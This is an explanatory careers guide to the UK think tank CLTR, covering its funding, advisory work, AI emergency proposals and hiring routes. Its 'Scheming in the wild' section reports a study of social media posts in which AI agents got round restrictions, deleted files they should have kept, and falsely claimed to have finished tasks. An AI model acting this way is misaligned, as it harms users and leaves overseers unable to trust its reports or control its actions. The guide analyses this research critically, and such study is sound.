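# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience as a career route into UK AI policy

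## What CLTR is and where it sits in UK AI policymaking

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in Whitehall, the part of London where many central government departments are based. It advises the UK government on extreme risks, its term for high-impact threats with global reach, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI. It has a little over twenty staff, no official powers and a few large donors. For someone who wants to work on AI governance, CLTR is a non-government employer whose work is aimed mainly at people in government.

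### Who makes UK AI policy

Britain has no AI act and no single AI regulator. As Lord Wood of Anfield told a fellow peer in September 2026, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The medicines regulator deals with a diagnostic tool, for instance, and the data protection regulator with a company that feeds customer records into a chatbot. That leaves a gap around the general-purpose models underneath, the ones that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build, because they belong to no one sector. Several bodies share the job of deciding what to do about those:

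- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) leads on AI policy. Its civil servants write the strategies and consultations, and would probably prepare an AI bill if ministers wanted one.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within DSIT. Its staff test advanced models and brief ministers on what they find. AISI relies on companies' cooperation, since no AI law obliges them to submit a model for testing.
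- The Cabinet Office coordinates between departments and has a large part in planning for national emergencies, so it matters for any risk that cuts across several ministries.
- Ministers take the decisions. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now sits in the Cabinet, as Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported.
- Parliament passes laws and questions ministers. Its committees can press a government but cannot make it act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for comprehensive AI legislation, and ministers replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

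A think tank's staff cannot draft the law, spend public money or order a company to do anything, and they see confidential material only if someone in government shares it. But they can choose a problem and work on it for years, while officials change posts often and work to a minister's timetable. Unlike officials, they can also talk to several departments and the opposition at once, and publish when they disagree. CLTR describes its service as giving government "extra hands". That only works if officials want the help, so its influence depends on access and reputation.

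### How CLTR began and what it works on

CLTR's legal name is Alpenglow Group Limited. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), it also used the name Alpenglow in public at first. CLTR's undated About page says it was founded "five years ago", so the company register is a better guide to the date. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a copy of the register data, gives the incorporation date as 11 November 2019, and Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED* lists Angus Mercer as a director from that day. His co-founder, Sophie Dannreuther, joined the board on 18 December 2020.

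Mercer, a lawyer, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to *Angus Mercer*, a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The founders complained that immediate political trouble takes up policymakers' attention while long-term problems wait. Ministers have little incentive to pay for pandemic preparations, because they bear the cost this year and nobody notices if the preparations work. CLTR calls resilience an insurance policy and holds that fairly small, cheap changes would make disasters less likely and the response to them much better.

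One weakness of the insurance comparison is that insurers price house fires from records of many fires, and no such record exists for AI systems escaping control. Anyone who thinks the odds are tiny will find even a modest premium too high. Covid-19 helped CLTR's case here by showing that governments could be unprepared for a risk many of them had already documented.

The case reached a wider public on 2 June 2021, when *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) set out how the UK could prepare for extreme risks. It argued that the world was living with "an unsustainably high level of extreme risk". The lead author was Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for work on threats to humanity's survival. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report to leaders everywhere when CLTR was only eighteen months old.

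Eleven people wrote the report, and several of them held roles at CLTR then or later. Cassidy Nelson and Jade Leung were directors of the company when the report came out. Nelson later ran CLTR's biosecurity work, Jess Whittlestone became its head of AI policy, and Piers Millett joined the board in 2024. CLTR grew out of a fairly small circle of researchers, many of them at Oxford and Cambridge, who already took catastrophic risk seriously.

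CLTR started with two founders and grew slowly at first, then quickly. The 2024 version of its *Our Team* page lists eleven people. Its accounts to 30 November 2024 list 15 employees, up from eight a year earlier, and it has since grown to more than twenty staff. Dannreuther left the board at the end of 2024.

CLTR's focus has narrowed as its staff has grown. In 2024 it had separate heads for AI, biosecurity and government risk management (how a state identifies and prepares for large hazards of any kind). *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a list kept by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes the same three areas. CLTR's 2026 job advertisements, however, describe its focus as extreme AI and biological risks. Its About page takes nearly all its examples of extreme risk from AI and pandemics, and places nuclear weapons and extreme climate impacts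 outside CLTR's current focus.

Risk management may well continue within the two remaining subjects, since much of AI policy involves spotting hazards and preparing for them. But CLTR was a more obvious fit in 2024 than it is now for a candidate interested in national resilience in general. CLTR still works on biosecurity, and was recruiting a *Biosecurity Policy Manager* in January 2026.

### Who pays, and whether it matters

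CLTR's early funding came largely from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that mostly distributes the wealth of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund had given CLTR over $2.8 million in three rounds by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on CLTR. The entry also lists $100,000 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and, citing CLTR's 2022 annual report, more than £1 million from a private foundation.

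The largest grant on record came later, from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records £4 million over three years for general support, plus a promise to match other donors' gifts pound for pound up to a further £3 million. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do much of their giving through Open Philanthropy, and the couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, lists the same grant on its site in *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Open Philanthropy awarded the grant in August 2024 and CLTR announced it on 10 October, so accounts differ on the date. Longterm Wiki preserves the announcement as *New grant announcement and match fund now live*.

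The match could bring in other donors, but it would not have made CLTR much less dependent on Open Philanthropy. If other donors gave the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would pay £7 million of the £10 million total. If nobody else gave anything, its £4 million would still come to about £1.3 million a year. Counting from the award, the three years end in August 2027, so someone weighing a job offer now might reasonably ask about funding after that date.

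CLTR's accounts show £3.84 million in the bank at the end of November 2024, about £1.1 million more than a year earlier, yet Endole lists its net assets as £272. The most likely explanation is that CLTR counts grants for future years as liabilities until it spends them. The accounts do not disclose turnover, so outsiders have to check CLTR's annual reports to see how much each donor gave.

Critics of effective altruism's part in AI policy worry that this kind of funding can influence policy even if donors give no orders. They argue that funders choose organisations that already share their view of the problem. Groups that put catastrophe first can then hire staff and brief officials, while groups that would start with discrimination or surveillance stay small. Officials hear the same view from several groups and may mistake it for expert consensus. This matters because a government has limited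 time for AI. Breese describes legislators caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms that AI already causes, such as its effects on mental health.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says on its funding page that donors have no influence over the outcomes of its work and must accept this in writing before they give. It also describes itself there as strictly independent and non-partisan, and says that its annual reports give details of its funders. On its About page, CLTR names effective altruism's focus on important, neglected and tractable problems as one inspiration, along with private-sector risk management and a concern for the victims of disasters.

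The written condition protects against a donor who wants a conclusion changed, but it does little about donors' choice of whom to fund, which they make before anyone signs. A critic could also point out that Open Philanthropy filed its grant under two of its focus areas, AI risk and biosecurity, and that CLTR has since narrowed to those two subjects. This is weak evidence of donor influence. The grant was for general support, so CLTR could have spent it on risk management, and the speed of AI progress would be reason enough to move people to AI. AISI has also funded some CLTR research with public money.

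CLTR is a non-profit company, not a registered charity, so the Charity Commission does not supervise it and donors cannot claim Gift Aid, the tax relief on charitable gifts. Applicants can probably judge CLTR's independence by whether its staff publish things their funders would dislike, and could fairly ask about this at interview.

### The position in December 2026

On 29 November, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the loss of control over AI, one of the risks CLTR exists to raise with ministers. Burnham, who had been in office about four months, read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, and the MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). According to Byrne, AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. AISI called this judgement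 highly uncertain. It also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that humans must remain in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out what the government wants other countries to agree to. It says people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. It also says developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check how well developers manage those risks. Finally, it says AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

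Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham hopes to turn these points into a "Manchester Compact" at the summit that November. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, so disputes between departments should reach him sooner. The statement credits AISI and the heads of AI companies with informing the Prime Minister's view, but does not name CLTR.

Any British AI bill will come later, and there may not be one. Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill, Business Quarter reported. Narayan had already shown little interest in legislation in the autumn, telling an interviewer that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because copyright law makes it illegal to train such a model there. John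 Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which falls well short of a ban.

Ministers also differ in emphasis. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the companies. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has rejected mandatory outside testing before release and warned that tighter rules could make Britain lose access to the best American systems, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*. The two positions are compatible if the checks stay voluntary, but companies could then refuse them.

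One difficulty with the international route is that Britain needs the United States and China on board, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. CLTR has long argued that the UK can have an outsized role as a convener and a testing ground for policy, and the Manchester Compact is a large bet on the UK as a convener. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that the Prime Minister's timeline will hold, given the first four months.

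A policy researcher starting at CLTR now is more likely to find openings in standards, incident reporting and the design of independent checks than in legislation. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

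## How CLTR advises government and works with the AI Security Institute

Since 2024 CLTR has argued that government should find out quickly when an AI system causes serious harm or acts against its users' instructions. The argument appears in a policy paper, a report on emergencies and a research project that AISI paid for, so it is a good example of how CLTR's advice develops.

### From a gap to a recommendation

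The 2024 paper addressed DSIT's lack of a full view of what was going wrong with AI. According to the trade publication UKAuthority, the department risked missing failures of AI in public services, discrimination by widely used models, deliberate misuse, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. This is probably partly because Britain relies on sector regulators, and an AI companion does not obviously fall under any of them.

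CLTR then suggested that DSIT's "central function", a team that looks at AI across sectors, could collect and respond to incident reports. The team would begin with whichever gap stakeholders thought most urgent and might later take in reports from every UK regulator. An official can act on a proposal this specific without waiting for a new law, which is harder with a general call for better oversight.

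Much of the work that follows happens in private. CLTR published a log of its activity for March to May 2024, and it gives a fair picture of who receives the advice:

- DSIT received a policy brief on how the developers of the most advanced models should manage risk. CLTR finished the brief for the department first and prepared it for publication afterwards. It was also advising several DSIT teams on regulation.
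- The Cabinet Office received six commentaries on its draft assessments of chronic risks, the kind that build up slowly. CLTR's AI and biosecurity teams both contributed.
- Labour, then in opposition, received a briefing on how government could organise its risk management. CLTR recommended a version of the "three lines" model from business, in which managers own their risks, a second team checks them and independent auditors check both.
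- Parliament received written evidence on the government's own use of AI, and oral evidence on engineering biology.
- Ministers met CLTR at a roundtable before the AI summit in Seoul.

The Cabinet Office commentaries are the most telling item because CLTR could hardly have written them unless officials had shared the drafts. They also suggest that the "extra hands" spend some of their time on CLTR's own agenda and some reading documents that officials need back soon. A new policy researcher can probably expect a good part of their writing to reach only a few officials and never appear under their name.

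### The report on AI emergencies

By September 2025 CLTR had expanded its argument about incident reporting into a much larger one about emergencies. Tommy Shaffer Shane, CLTR's director of AI policy, who also wrote the 2024 paper, set it out in *Preparing for AI security incidents*. The report made 34 proposals for the AI bill that ministers were then expected to introduce. CLTR gave it to TIME before publication and timed its release for the Labour Party conference, where ministers, advisers and journalists gather.

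The main finding was that the government lacked the legal powers to step in during an AI crisis, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Officials would have to rely on laws written 20 or 50 years ago for other purposes. Shaffer Shane told TIME that officials who needed to act within hours might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The report also called existing safeguards fragile because they depend heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies.

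CLTR's answer borrowed from the way Britain handles biological threats. Nathan Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, sets out its four parts:

1. Anticipation: government gets access to information about threats from advanced AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for them.
2. Prevention: government and companies manage the risks they already know about, in proportion to the danger.
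3. Preparation: officials and leading AI companies regularly rehearse their response.
4. Response: government has strong powers to direct companies during an acute incident.

The bill would require companies to report serious incidents. In an emergency, ministers could demand information from a company, tell it what to do and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. CLTR also wanted the government to publish a national AI security strategy, so that outsiders could hold the government to it.

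This approach differs from that of the European Union, whose AI Act regulates the models themselves. Shaffer Shane acknowledged that emergency preparedness assumes Britain will not get that kind of intervention and will face "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". This is a realistic position for a country that hosts few of the leading developers and does not want a quarrel with Washington. It may seem too modest to someone who thinks the first serious loss of control could be irreversible, because even a good response would then be little use.

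The emergency powers have practical limits too. An order to restrict access can work on a model that a company runs on its own computers, but not on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Enforcement against an American company could be slow. And if hospitals and banks depend on a model, cutting it off may cause a second emergency. These limits are reasons to rehearse and to write the powers carefully, and they make the rehearsals and the reporting duty look more dependable than the powers themselves.

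Britain still has no AI bill that could include the proposals. The principles the Prime Minister proposed in November 2026 include prompt incident reporting, but they impose no duty on any company and give ministers no power to restrict a model in an emergency.

### Are CLTR's staff "embedded"?

People sometimes describe CLTR as an embedded adviser. This could mean that it works closely with government from outside, which the 2024 log supports, or that its staff work inside a department.

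The EA Forum profile of CLTR lists "facilitating expert placements into government" among its activities, but gives no names, departments or dates. On its About page, CLTR offers expertise and extra help but doesn't describe a standing placement scheme, and the 2024 log lists briefs, commentaries and meetings but no secondments. Applicants should therefore treat a CLTR job as a post outside government, and ask at interview whether anyone on the team has recently worked inside a department.

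Some people work in government on secondment from other organisations, which is controversial. The department and the outside employer agree what the person will do, for how long, and who pays the salary. The person reports to the department's managers and can see internal papers, but remains employed by the outside organisation and returns to it at the end. The department gets expertise quickly, and the employer gets back someone who knows how the department works.

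In March 2026 openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, and the Ellison Institute of Technology had both placed senior staff in DSIT. The AI company Faculty had placed one employee there. The civil servant in the headline led the government's AI programme before the Tony Blair Institute hired them and seconded them straight back to the same job. The article, by Ethan Shone, also described a Tony Blair Institute employee who spent 11 months in DSIT and said on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main blueprint for AI.

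The objection is partly about the rules that restrict what British officials can do after they leave, which are meant to stop them from lobbying old colleagues. For example, when DSIT's head of AI incubation left for the Tony Blair Institute in spring 2026, the department told them to keep out of commercial discussions that might involve the new employer while they were still in post (DSIT transparency data, 2026). Rules like these are designed for people who leave one job and start another. Someone who changes employer and returns to the same post holds both jobs at once, which is why openDemocracy called the arrangement a potential loophole.

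It is also about policy. A secondee can favour their employer's view of a problem without instructions, since they probably joined the organisation because they shared that view.

Secondments are usually defended on the grounds that government lacks people who understand AI. This was plainly true in June 2023, when DSIT had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The argument is weaker for later years because the state has shown it can hire its own experts when it decides to. A secondment is easier to defend when the skill is rare, the posting is short and the department publishes who is paying.

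CLTR does not have the commercial interests of a company like Faculty, but the policy half of the objection would still apply. A CLTR secondee who drafted rules on incident reporting would be writing a policy that their employer campaigns for, using money from donors who worry about the same risks. When advice comes from outside government, officials at least know whose it is and can discount it.

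People also move permanently between CLTR and AISI. Jade Leung, a co-author of *Future Proof* and a director of CLTR's company in 2021, had become AISI's chief technology officer by May 2024. A permanent move raises fewer questions about divided loyalty, but it means that CLTR's network and AISI's leadership overlap.

### Bletchley and the start of AISI

CLTR was active around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the government launched what became AISI. In August 2023, CLTR and CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for UK policymakers. CLTR's news page from the time also lists a post on its summit work (30 August), a report on the overlap between AI and biological risk (18 October), and reflections on the summit, posted two weeks after it ended.

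So officials had CLTR's advice while they were planning the summit. It is much harder to tell whether that advice changed the agenda, because so many others were advising them too. In its summary of engagement before the summit, the UK Government counted hundreds of individuals, businesses and civil society organisations. There is overlap with CLTR's interests, but by autumn 2023 a great many people wanted governments to test advanced models. Showing that CLTR's advice led to AISI being created would require evidence from the officials who made the decision.

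The relationship has been firmer since 2026, when AISI's Challenge Fund paid CLTR to build a prototype "observatory" for AI incidents and write up the results.

### Scheming in the wild

AI safety researchers use "scheming" to describe an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from what its users or developers intend. Most of the evidence for it comes from laboratory tests, but a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, and critics say some scenarios push models into misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) instead looked for evidence in ordinary use.

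Their material was posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. People who catch an AI system doing something alarming often post a screenshot of it. The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
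| Posts that passed a first screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for credible evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicate reports | 698 |

The study describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, which makes the number sound more significant than it is. The first screening was deliberately set to let borderline posts through, and only about one in 200 of the posts that passed it scored 5 or more. The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category broader than scheming because it includes systems that openly ignore an instruction.

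A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the scoring. To check it, two experts scored 52 posts by hand. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between the model and their combined view, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is reassuring, but the sample was small, and the researchers picked the posts to include clear examples of each behaviour, which made the test easier than a random sample would have. About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9.

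Typical cases involved software agents that got round a restriction, deleted files they should have kept, or told a user they had finished work they had not done. Most of the harm was small or easy to reverse, and the researchers found no catastrophic incidents. They concede that the more damaging cases are hard to attribute to scheming, because a system that misunderstands an instruction can do the same damage as one that disregards it.

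The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise that drew attention. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion of AI cannot account for the whole increase.

The increase in reports does not show that AI systems became five times as likely to misbehave. Several widely used agents came out during those months, and if people gave agents five times as much work, a constant rate of misbehaviour would produce the same increase. Nobody outside the companies knows how many interactions took place. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that their method cannot measure how prone a model is to scheme.

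Relying on public posts brings other problems. Screenshots can be fake and users exaggerate, so the researchers told the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and anything with an equally good innocent explanation. X also has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so the study probably overrepresents coding agents compared with AI in hospitals or schools. To address this, the researchers suggest also searching other platforms, such as Reddit. They think a substantial number of incidents go unreported because companies keep them confidential or users do not recognise them. They argue that the true rate is therefore almost certainly higher, but that nobody can tell by how much without the companies' own monitoring data.

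They compare the method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report side effects of medicines. No single report is fully reliable, but a regulator can use a cluster of them to decide where to look. The comparison is fair but limited, because a medicines regulator can set reports against the number of prescriptions, and CLTR has no equivalent figure for AI. Companies do have that information, which supports the case for the reporting duty in the 2025 report. The Observatory is roughly what an outsider can build without legal powers, and the gaps in its data are a good argument for such powers.

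The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures CLTR released on 28 August. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) gives a total of 1,664 by 9 August and an average of 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August, the highest so far.

Incidents seem to have risen less steadily than headlines such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) suggest. The study's last month, which ended in mid-March, had about 10 incidents a day. June had about five and July about 10 again. If the Observatory still counts in the same way, incidents roughly halved in the spring and then returned to their earlier level, with a new high only in early August. A change in what people post about could explain this pattern as easily as a change in the systems. This is a reason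 to use the Observatory's counts to decide where to investigate, and to be careful about quoting them as a measure of risk.

### How much influence CLTR has had

CLTR's own publications are the fullest but least independent source on its influence. Its log counts briefs and meetings, which are evidence of access, but includes little about what officials did next. Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* preserves an announcement that promises an account of CLTR's "achievements and high-impact activity". The announcement contains praise for Britain's progress on AI safety and its 2023 biosecurity strategy, but no claim that CLTR was responsible for either.

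CLTR's influence on the biosecurity strategy is hard to trace. CLTR published proposals on biosecurity in September 2022, before the strategy came out, so it may well have contributed. But other experts were also giving advice, so agreement between the two documents would not prove that it did. It is easier to see the government's influence on CLTR, which in 2025 modelled its AI framework on the government's approach to biological security.

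Founders Pledge, which recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023, credits it with giving direct policy advice to senior officials. This is stronger evidence than CLTR's own account, because Founders Pledge vets organisations before it funds them. But Founders Pledge has also given CLTR money, so it has some interest in believing that its grants worked.

Incident reporting is a useful test of CLTR's influence because the dates are clear. CLTR asked for it in 2024 and again in 2025, and in November 2026 the Prime Minister adopted a version of it as a principle. The timing is consistent with CLTR having influenced the decision, but also with the more ordinary explanation that the idea was already in circulation. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, and Burnham credited AISI and the heads of AI companies in his statement. CLTR may have helped to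 keep the idea in front of officials during the years when ministers were doing little about it, which would be a real contribution but is nearly impossible to measure.

The AISI grant is better evidence than any of these, because a government body spent public money on CLTR's work. It shows that AISI thought the Observatory was worth trying. Showing that the work changed what government does would take a further step, such as AISI running the system itself or a minister changing a policy because of what it found.

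## How people get hired: jobs, contracts and fellowships

CLTR employs salaried staff and hires contractors for short pieces of work. It also proposes projects to GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, whose fellows can spend three months on them. A policy job suits someone who can already run a project alone, and a contract suits someone with another source of income. The GovAI route is mostly for people moving into the field from other work. By December 2026, all of these openings with fixed deadlines had closed.

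### Policy jobs

The fullest description of AI policy work at CLTR is its advertisement for an *AI Policy Manager/ Senior AI Policy Manager*, which is still on a job board. It gives a deadline of 9 June but no year. The year was probably 2025, because the advertisement uses the name AISI took in February 2025 and offers 28 days' leave, while CLTR's advertisements from January 2026 onwards offer 30. The salary range would therefore be about eighteen months old.

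CLTR expected the new manager to spend about 60% of their time on policy development, which meant finding gaps in policy, interviewing experts, running workshops and writing recommendations. About 25% would go on government engagement, which meant meeting officials, commenting on government plans and answering requests for analysis. The remaining 15% would go on teamwork, which covered strategy, feedback to colleagues and projects with other units.

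Even the three days of policy development consist mostly of short projects, each meant to end in a recommendation that CLTR can argue for. A researcher who wants to spend a year on one question would probably find this frustrating. CLTR's examples of its recent work were workshops with DSIT and civil society groups on AI legislation, proposals to AISI on preparing for more advanced AI, and a roundtable at which it pressed the Secretary of State to regulate the most powerful models.

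CLTR set no degree requirement. It asked for experience of research, policy or advocacy in AI or a related field, and ideally some understanding of the UK government. Candidates also had to be able to build relationships with officials and parliamentarians from scratch and change direction quickly. Expertise in regulation, incident response, preparing for very advanced AI, or military risks was a bonus. CLTR thought it might hire two people, and offered £2,000 to anyone who referred the successful candidate.

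In January 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advertised two Biosecurity Policy Manager posts with the same 60/25/15 split. Senior candidates also needed experience in policy or advocacy and in managing people. One version of the job required a background in both machine learning and biology, and involved assessing the biological risks of general AI models and specialised tools. That makes the biosecurity team a possible route into AI governance for a scientist who might struggle to compete for a general AI policy post. The duties also included helping with fundraising.

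Operations jobs at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) are a separate career path from policy research. Its *Operations Associate* listing covered two permanent posts, one of them in the AI Policy Unit, where the associate would manage the director's diary, track publications and help write grant applications. CLTR warned that the role was probably wrong for anyone who wanted to move into policy research, so it would be unwise to take the job in the hope of doing so there.

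The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2026) advertised for a more senior operations manager to look after IT, security and compliance. The manager would also spend half a day a week supporting a Risk Management Unit, so CLTR still had a team for its third subject, risk management, in June 2026.

| Post | Salary | Visa sponsorship | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Manager | £65,388 to £93,723 | Possible | 9 June, probably 2025 |
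| Biosecurity Policy Manager | £70,000 to £90,000 | Possible | 18 January 2026 |
| Operations Manager | About £68,000 | No | 22 June 2026 |
| Operations Associate | About £55,000 | No | 1 July 2026 |

CLTR's terms depend on the job. It was willing to discuss the salary with any candidate for whom it was an obstacle, and to go a little above the range for an exceptional AI policy candidate. In *Strategic Communications Lead*, from May 2026, it also said it might sponsor a visa for the communications post. Overseas applicants could save hours by asking how likely sponsorship is before they fill in the form.

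Benefits are much the same for every salaried post. Staff get 30 days' leave plus public holidays, private health insurance, life insurance, £3,000 a year for training and £5,000 a year, before tax, for wellbeing. CLTR also matches pension contributions up to 7% of salary, which is worth up to £4,900 a year on a £70,000 salary. Policy staff can live anywhere in the UK but must come to the London office at least two days a week, including Mondays.

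Job boards don't reliably show whether CLTR is hiring. In June 2026, the *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* page on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, showed no open roles, although CLTR was recruiting for operations that month. Other boards carry old advertisements that look new. CLTR's own website is the place to check.

### Selection and the work test

CLTR described its selection process most fully for its biosecurity manager roles. Applicants sent a CV, details of two referees and answers to three to six questions, with a limit of 150 to 250 words each. CLTR expected this to take one to four hours. Those who got through had a 90-minute online session combining a work test and an interview, then a 60-minute final interview, after which CLTR checked references. It aimed to make offers by the end of February, about six weeks after the deadline.

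A successful candidate would therefore spend 3.5 to 6.5 hours on the process, plus preparation. That is fairly light for a job at this salary. CLTR has not published how many people apply, so the odds of being hired are unknown.

Hiring for other posts was similar. Applicants for the operations jobs had to submit a CV and a cover letter, then have a first interview online and a final one in person in London. For a fellowship manager in summer 2026, CLTR planned online work tests and interviews, then final interviews at its London office. The surviving copy of the AI Policy Manager advertisement does not list the stages, but they were probably similar.

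CLTR gives no details of what is in the work test. Going by the job description, it would have to show that a candidate can turn a broad worry into something an official could do, and do it quickly. Suppose the task were to advise DSIT, in half a page, on how to learn about AI incidents without a new law. The answer below is an illustration, invented for this purpose:

> DSIT should ask two departments to add a reporting clause to new contracts for AI agents. Suppliers would have to tell DSIT within 72 hours if an agent deleted records, bypassed an access control or falsely reported that a task was finished. No new law is needed because the government is the customer. The clause would miss incidents in the private sector, and some suppliers would charge more to accept it. DSIT should review it after six months. If few reports arrive, it should first check whether suppliers can detect incidents,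 since agents may be behaving well or suppliers may not be looking for problems.

The answer is useful to an official because it states who should act and what power they would use. It also states the main gap and the likely cost, and flags in advance a result that would be easy to misread. A weaker candidate might use the half page to explain why losing control of AI would be terrible, but the official probably knows that already and still has to decide what to do.

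A written answer is weaker evidence of a candidate's ability than it once was, because a chatbot can produce a competent brief in seconds. During the interview in the same session, CLTR can ask why the candidate chose 72 hours or what a department's lawyers would object to, so it helps candidates to propose only what they can defend aloud.

### Short contracts

The only contract aimed specifically at AI policy researchers is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Expression of Interest*, which offered roughly £50 to £70 an hour. CLTR would send a research question, discuss it on a call and expect a draft of two to five pages within one to four weeks. The contractor might compare draft AI laws from several countries, write 750 words on open models for a longer report, or prepare the AI Policy Manager for a panel. The work could be done remotely from any time zone within six hours of London.

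A contract could be as short as three to five days over a month, or as long as two days a week for six months. Assuming an eight-hour day, five days would pay £2,000 to £2,800 and the longest arrangement about £21,000 to £29,000. Contractors do not usually get paid leave or an employer's pension, so the hourly rate makes the work look better paid than it is when compared with a salaried job. CLTR said the contract was unlikely to be extended or to lead to a permanent role.

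The call is undated and its deadline is "ongoing", but it appeared on CLTR's old website in July 2024 or earlier. Nothing confirms that it is still open. An interested researcher could email CLTR and wait for a reply before preparing an application.

More recent contracts have been for specific skills. CLTR's *Contractor* listing was for someone to review scientific literature for its biosecurity team for 5 to 20 hours a week between November 2025 and January 2026. In the *Infrastructure Engineer* call, which closed on 3 August 2026, CLTR's AI team offered £700 to £800 a day for a part-time engineer to rebuild its AI incident Observatory.

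That engineer would add sources such as Reddit, keep evidence that users later delete and eventually let outsiders search the data. CLTR wanted people who had built large systems in industry, and said they did not need a research background. The role suits a software engineer who cares about AI risk but does not want to write policy better than anything else CLTR has advertised. It also paid far more per day than the older research contract.

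In June 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was accepting applications on a rolling basis for a remote contract role as *Publications Editor*. The call may still be open.

A contract makes most sense for someone who wants a policy writing sample and a referee inside CLTR, and who can accept that it may lead to nothing further. Much of the writing goes into other people's reports or meetings, so it helps to agree at the start whether the contractor will be credited or can show the work to a future employer.

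### GovAI's applied track

GovAI runs three-month fellowships twice a year. Fellows on the applied track do practical projects rather than traditional research. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists CLTR and AISI among the organisations that submitted projects in summer 2026. Past fellows have organised events, managed policy engagement, designed training for policymakers and written memos on live policy questions. Fellows also attend seminars and meet people who work in the field.

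GovAI aims the track at people with experience in areas such as communications, policy, events or operations, and at researchers who want to change direction. It thinks the track suits people who want jobs that are not mainly research. This is a drawback for readers who mainly want to do research, though perhaps a small one for those aiming at CLTR, where much of the work is persuading officials.

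The winter fellowship runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027, full-time and in person in London. It pays £12,000, or about £1,000 a week, roughly four fifths of the weekly pay at the bottom of CLTR's AI Policy Manager range. GovAI helps with travel to London and can sponsor a three-month visa.

Candidates submit a written application, and some also take a 20-minute abstract reasoning test. A paid work test, a remote interview and reference checks follow. The deadline was 12 July 2026, six months before the start. If GovAI leaves a similar gap for summer 2027, applications for a June start would close in December or January, so its website is worth checking now.

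GovAI accepts around 0.5% of applicants to cohorts of 60 to 70 people, according to GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*. If both figures are accurate, each cohort attracts 12,000 to 14,000 applications. The figures cover the whole fellowship, in London and Washington, and the acceptance rate for the applied track alone could be quite different. Successful applicants may still not work with CLTR, which is one of several partners and may not offer a project every time.

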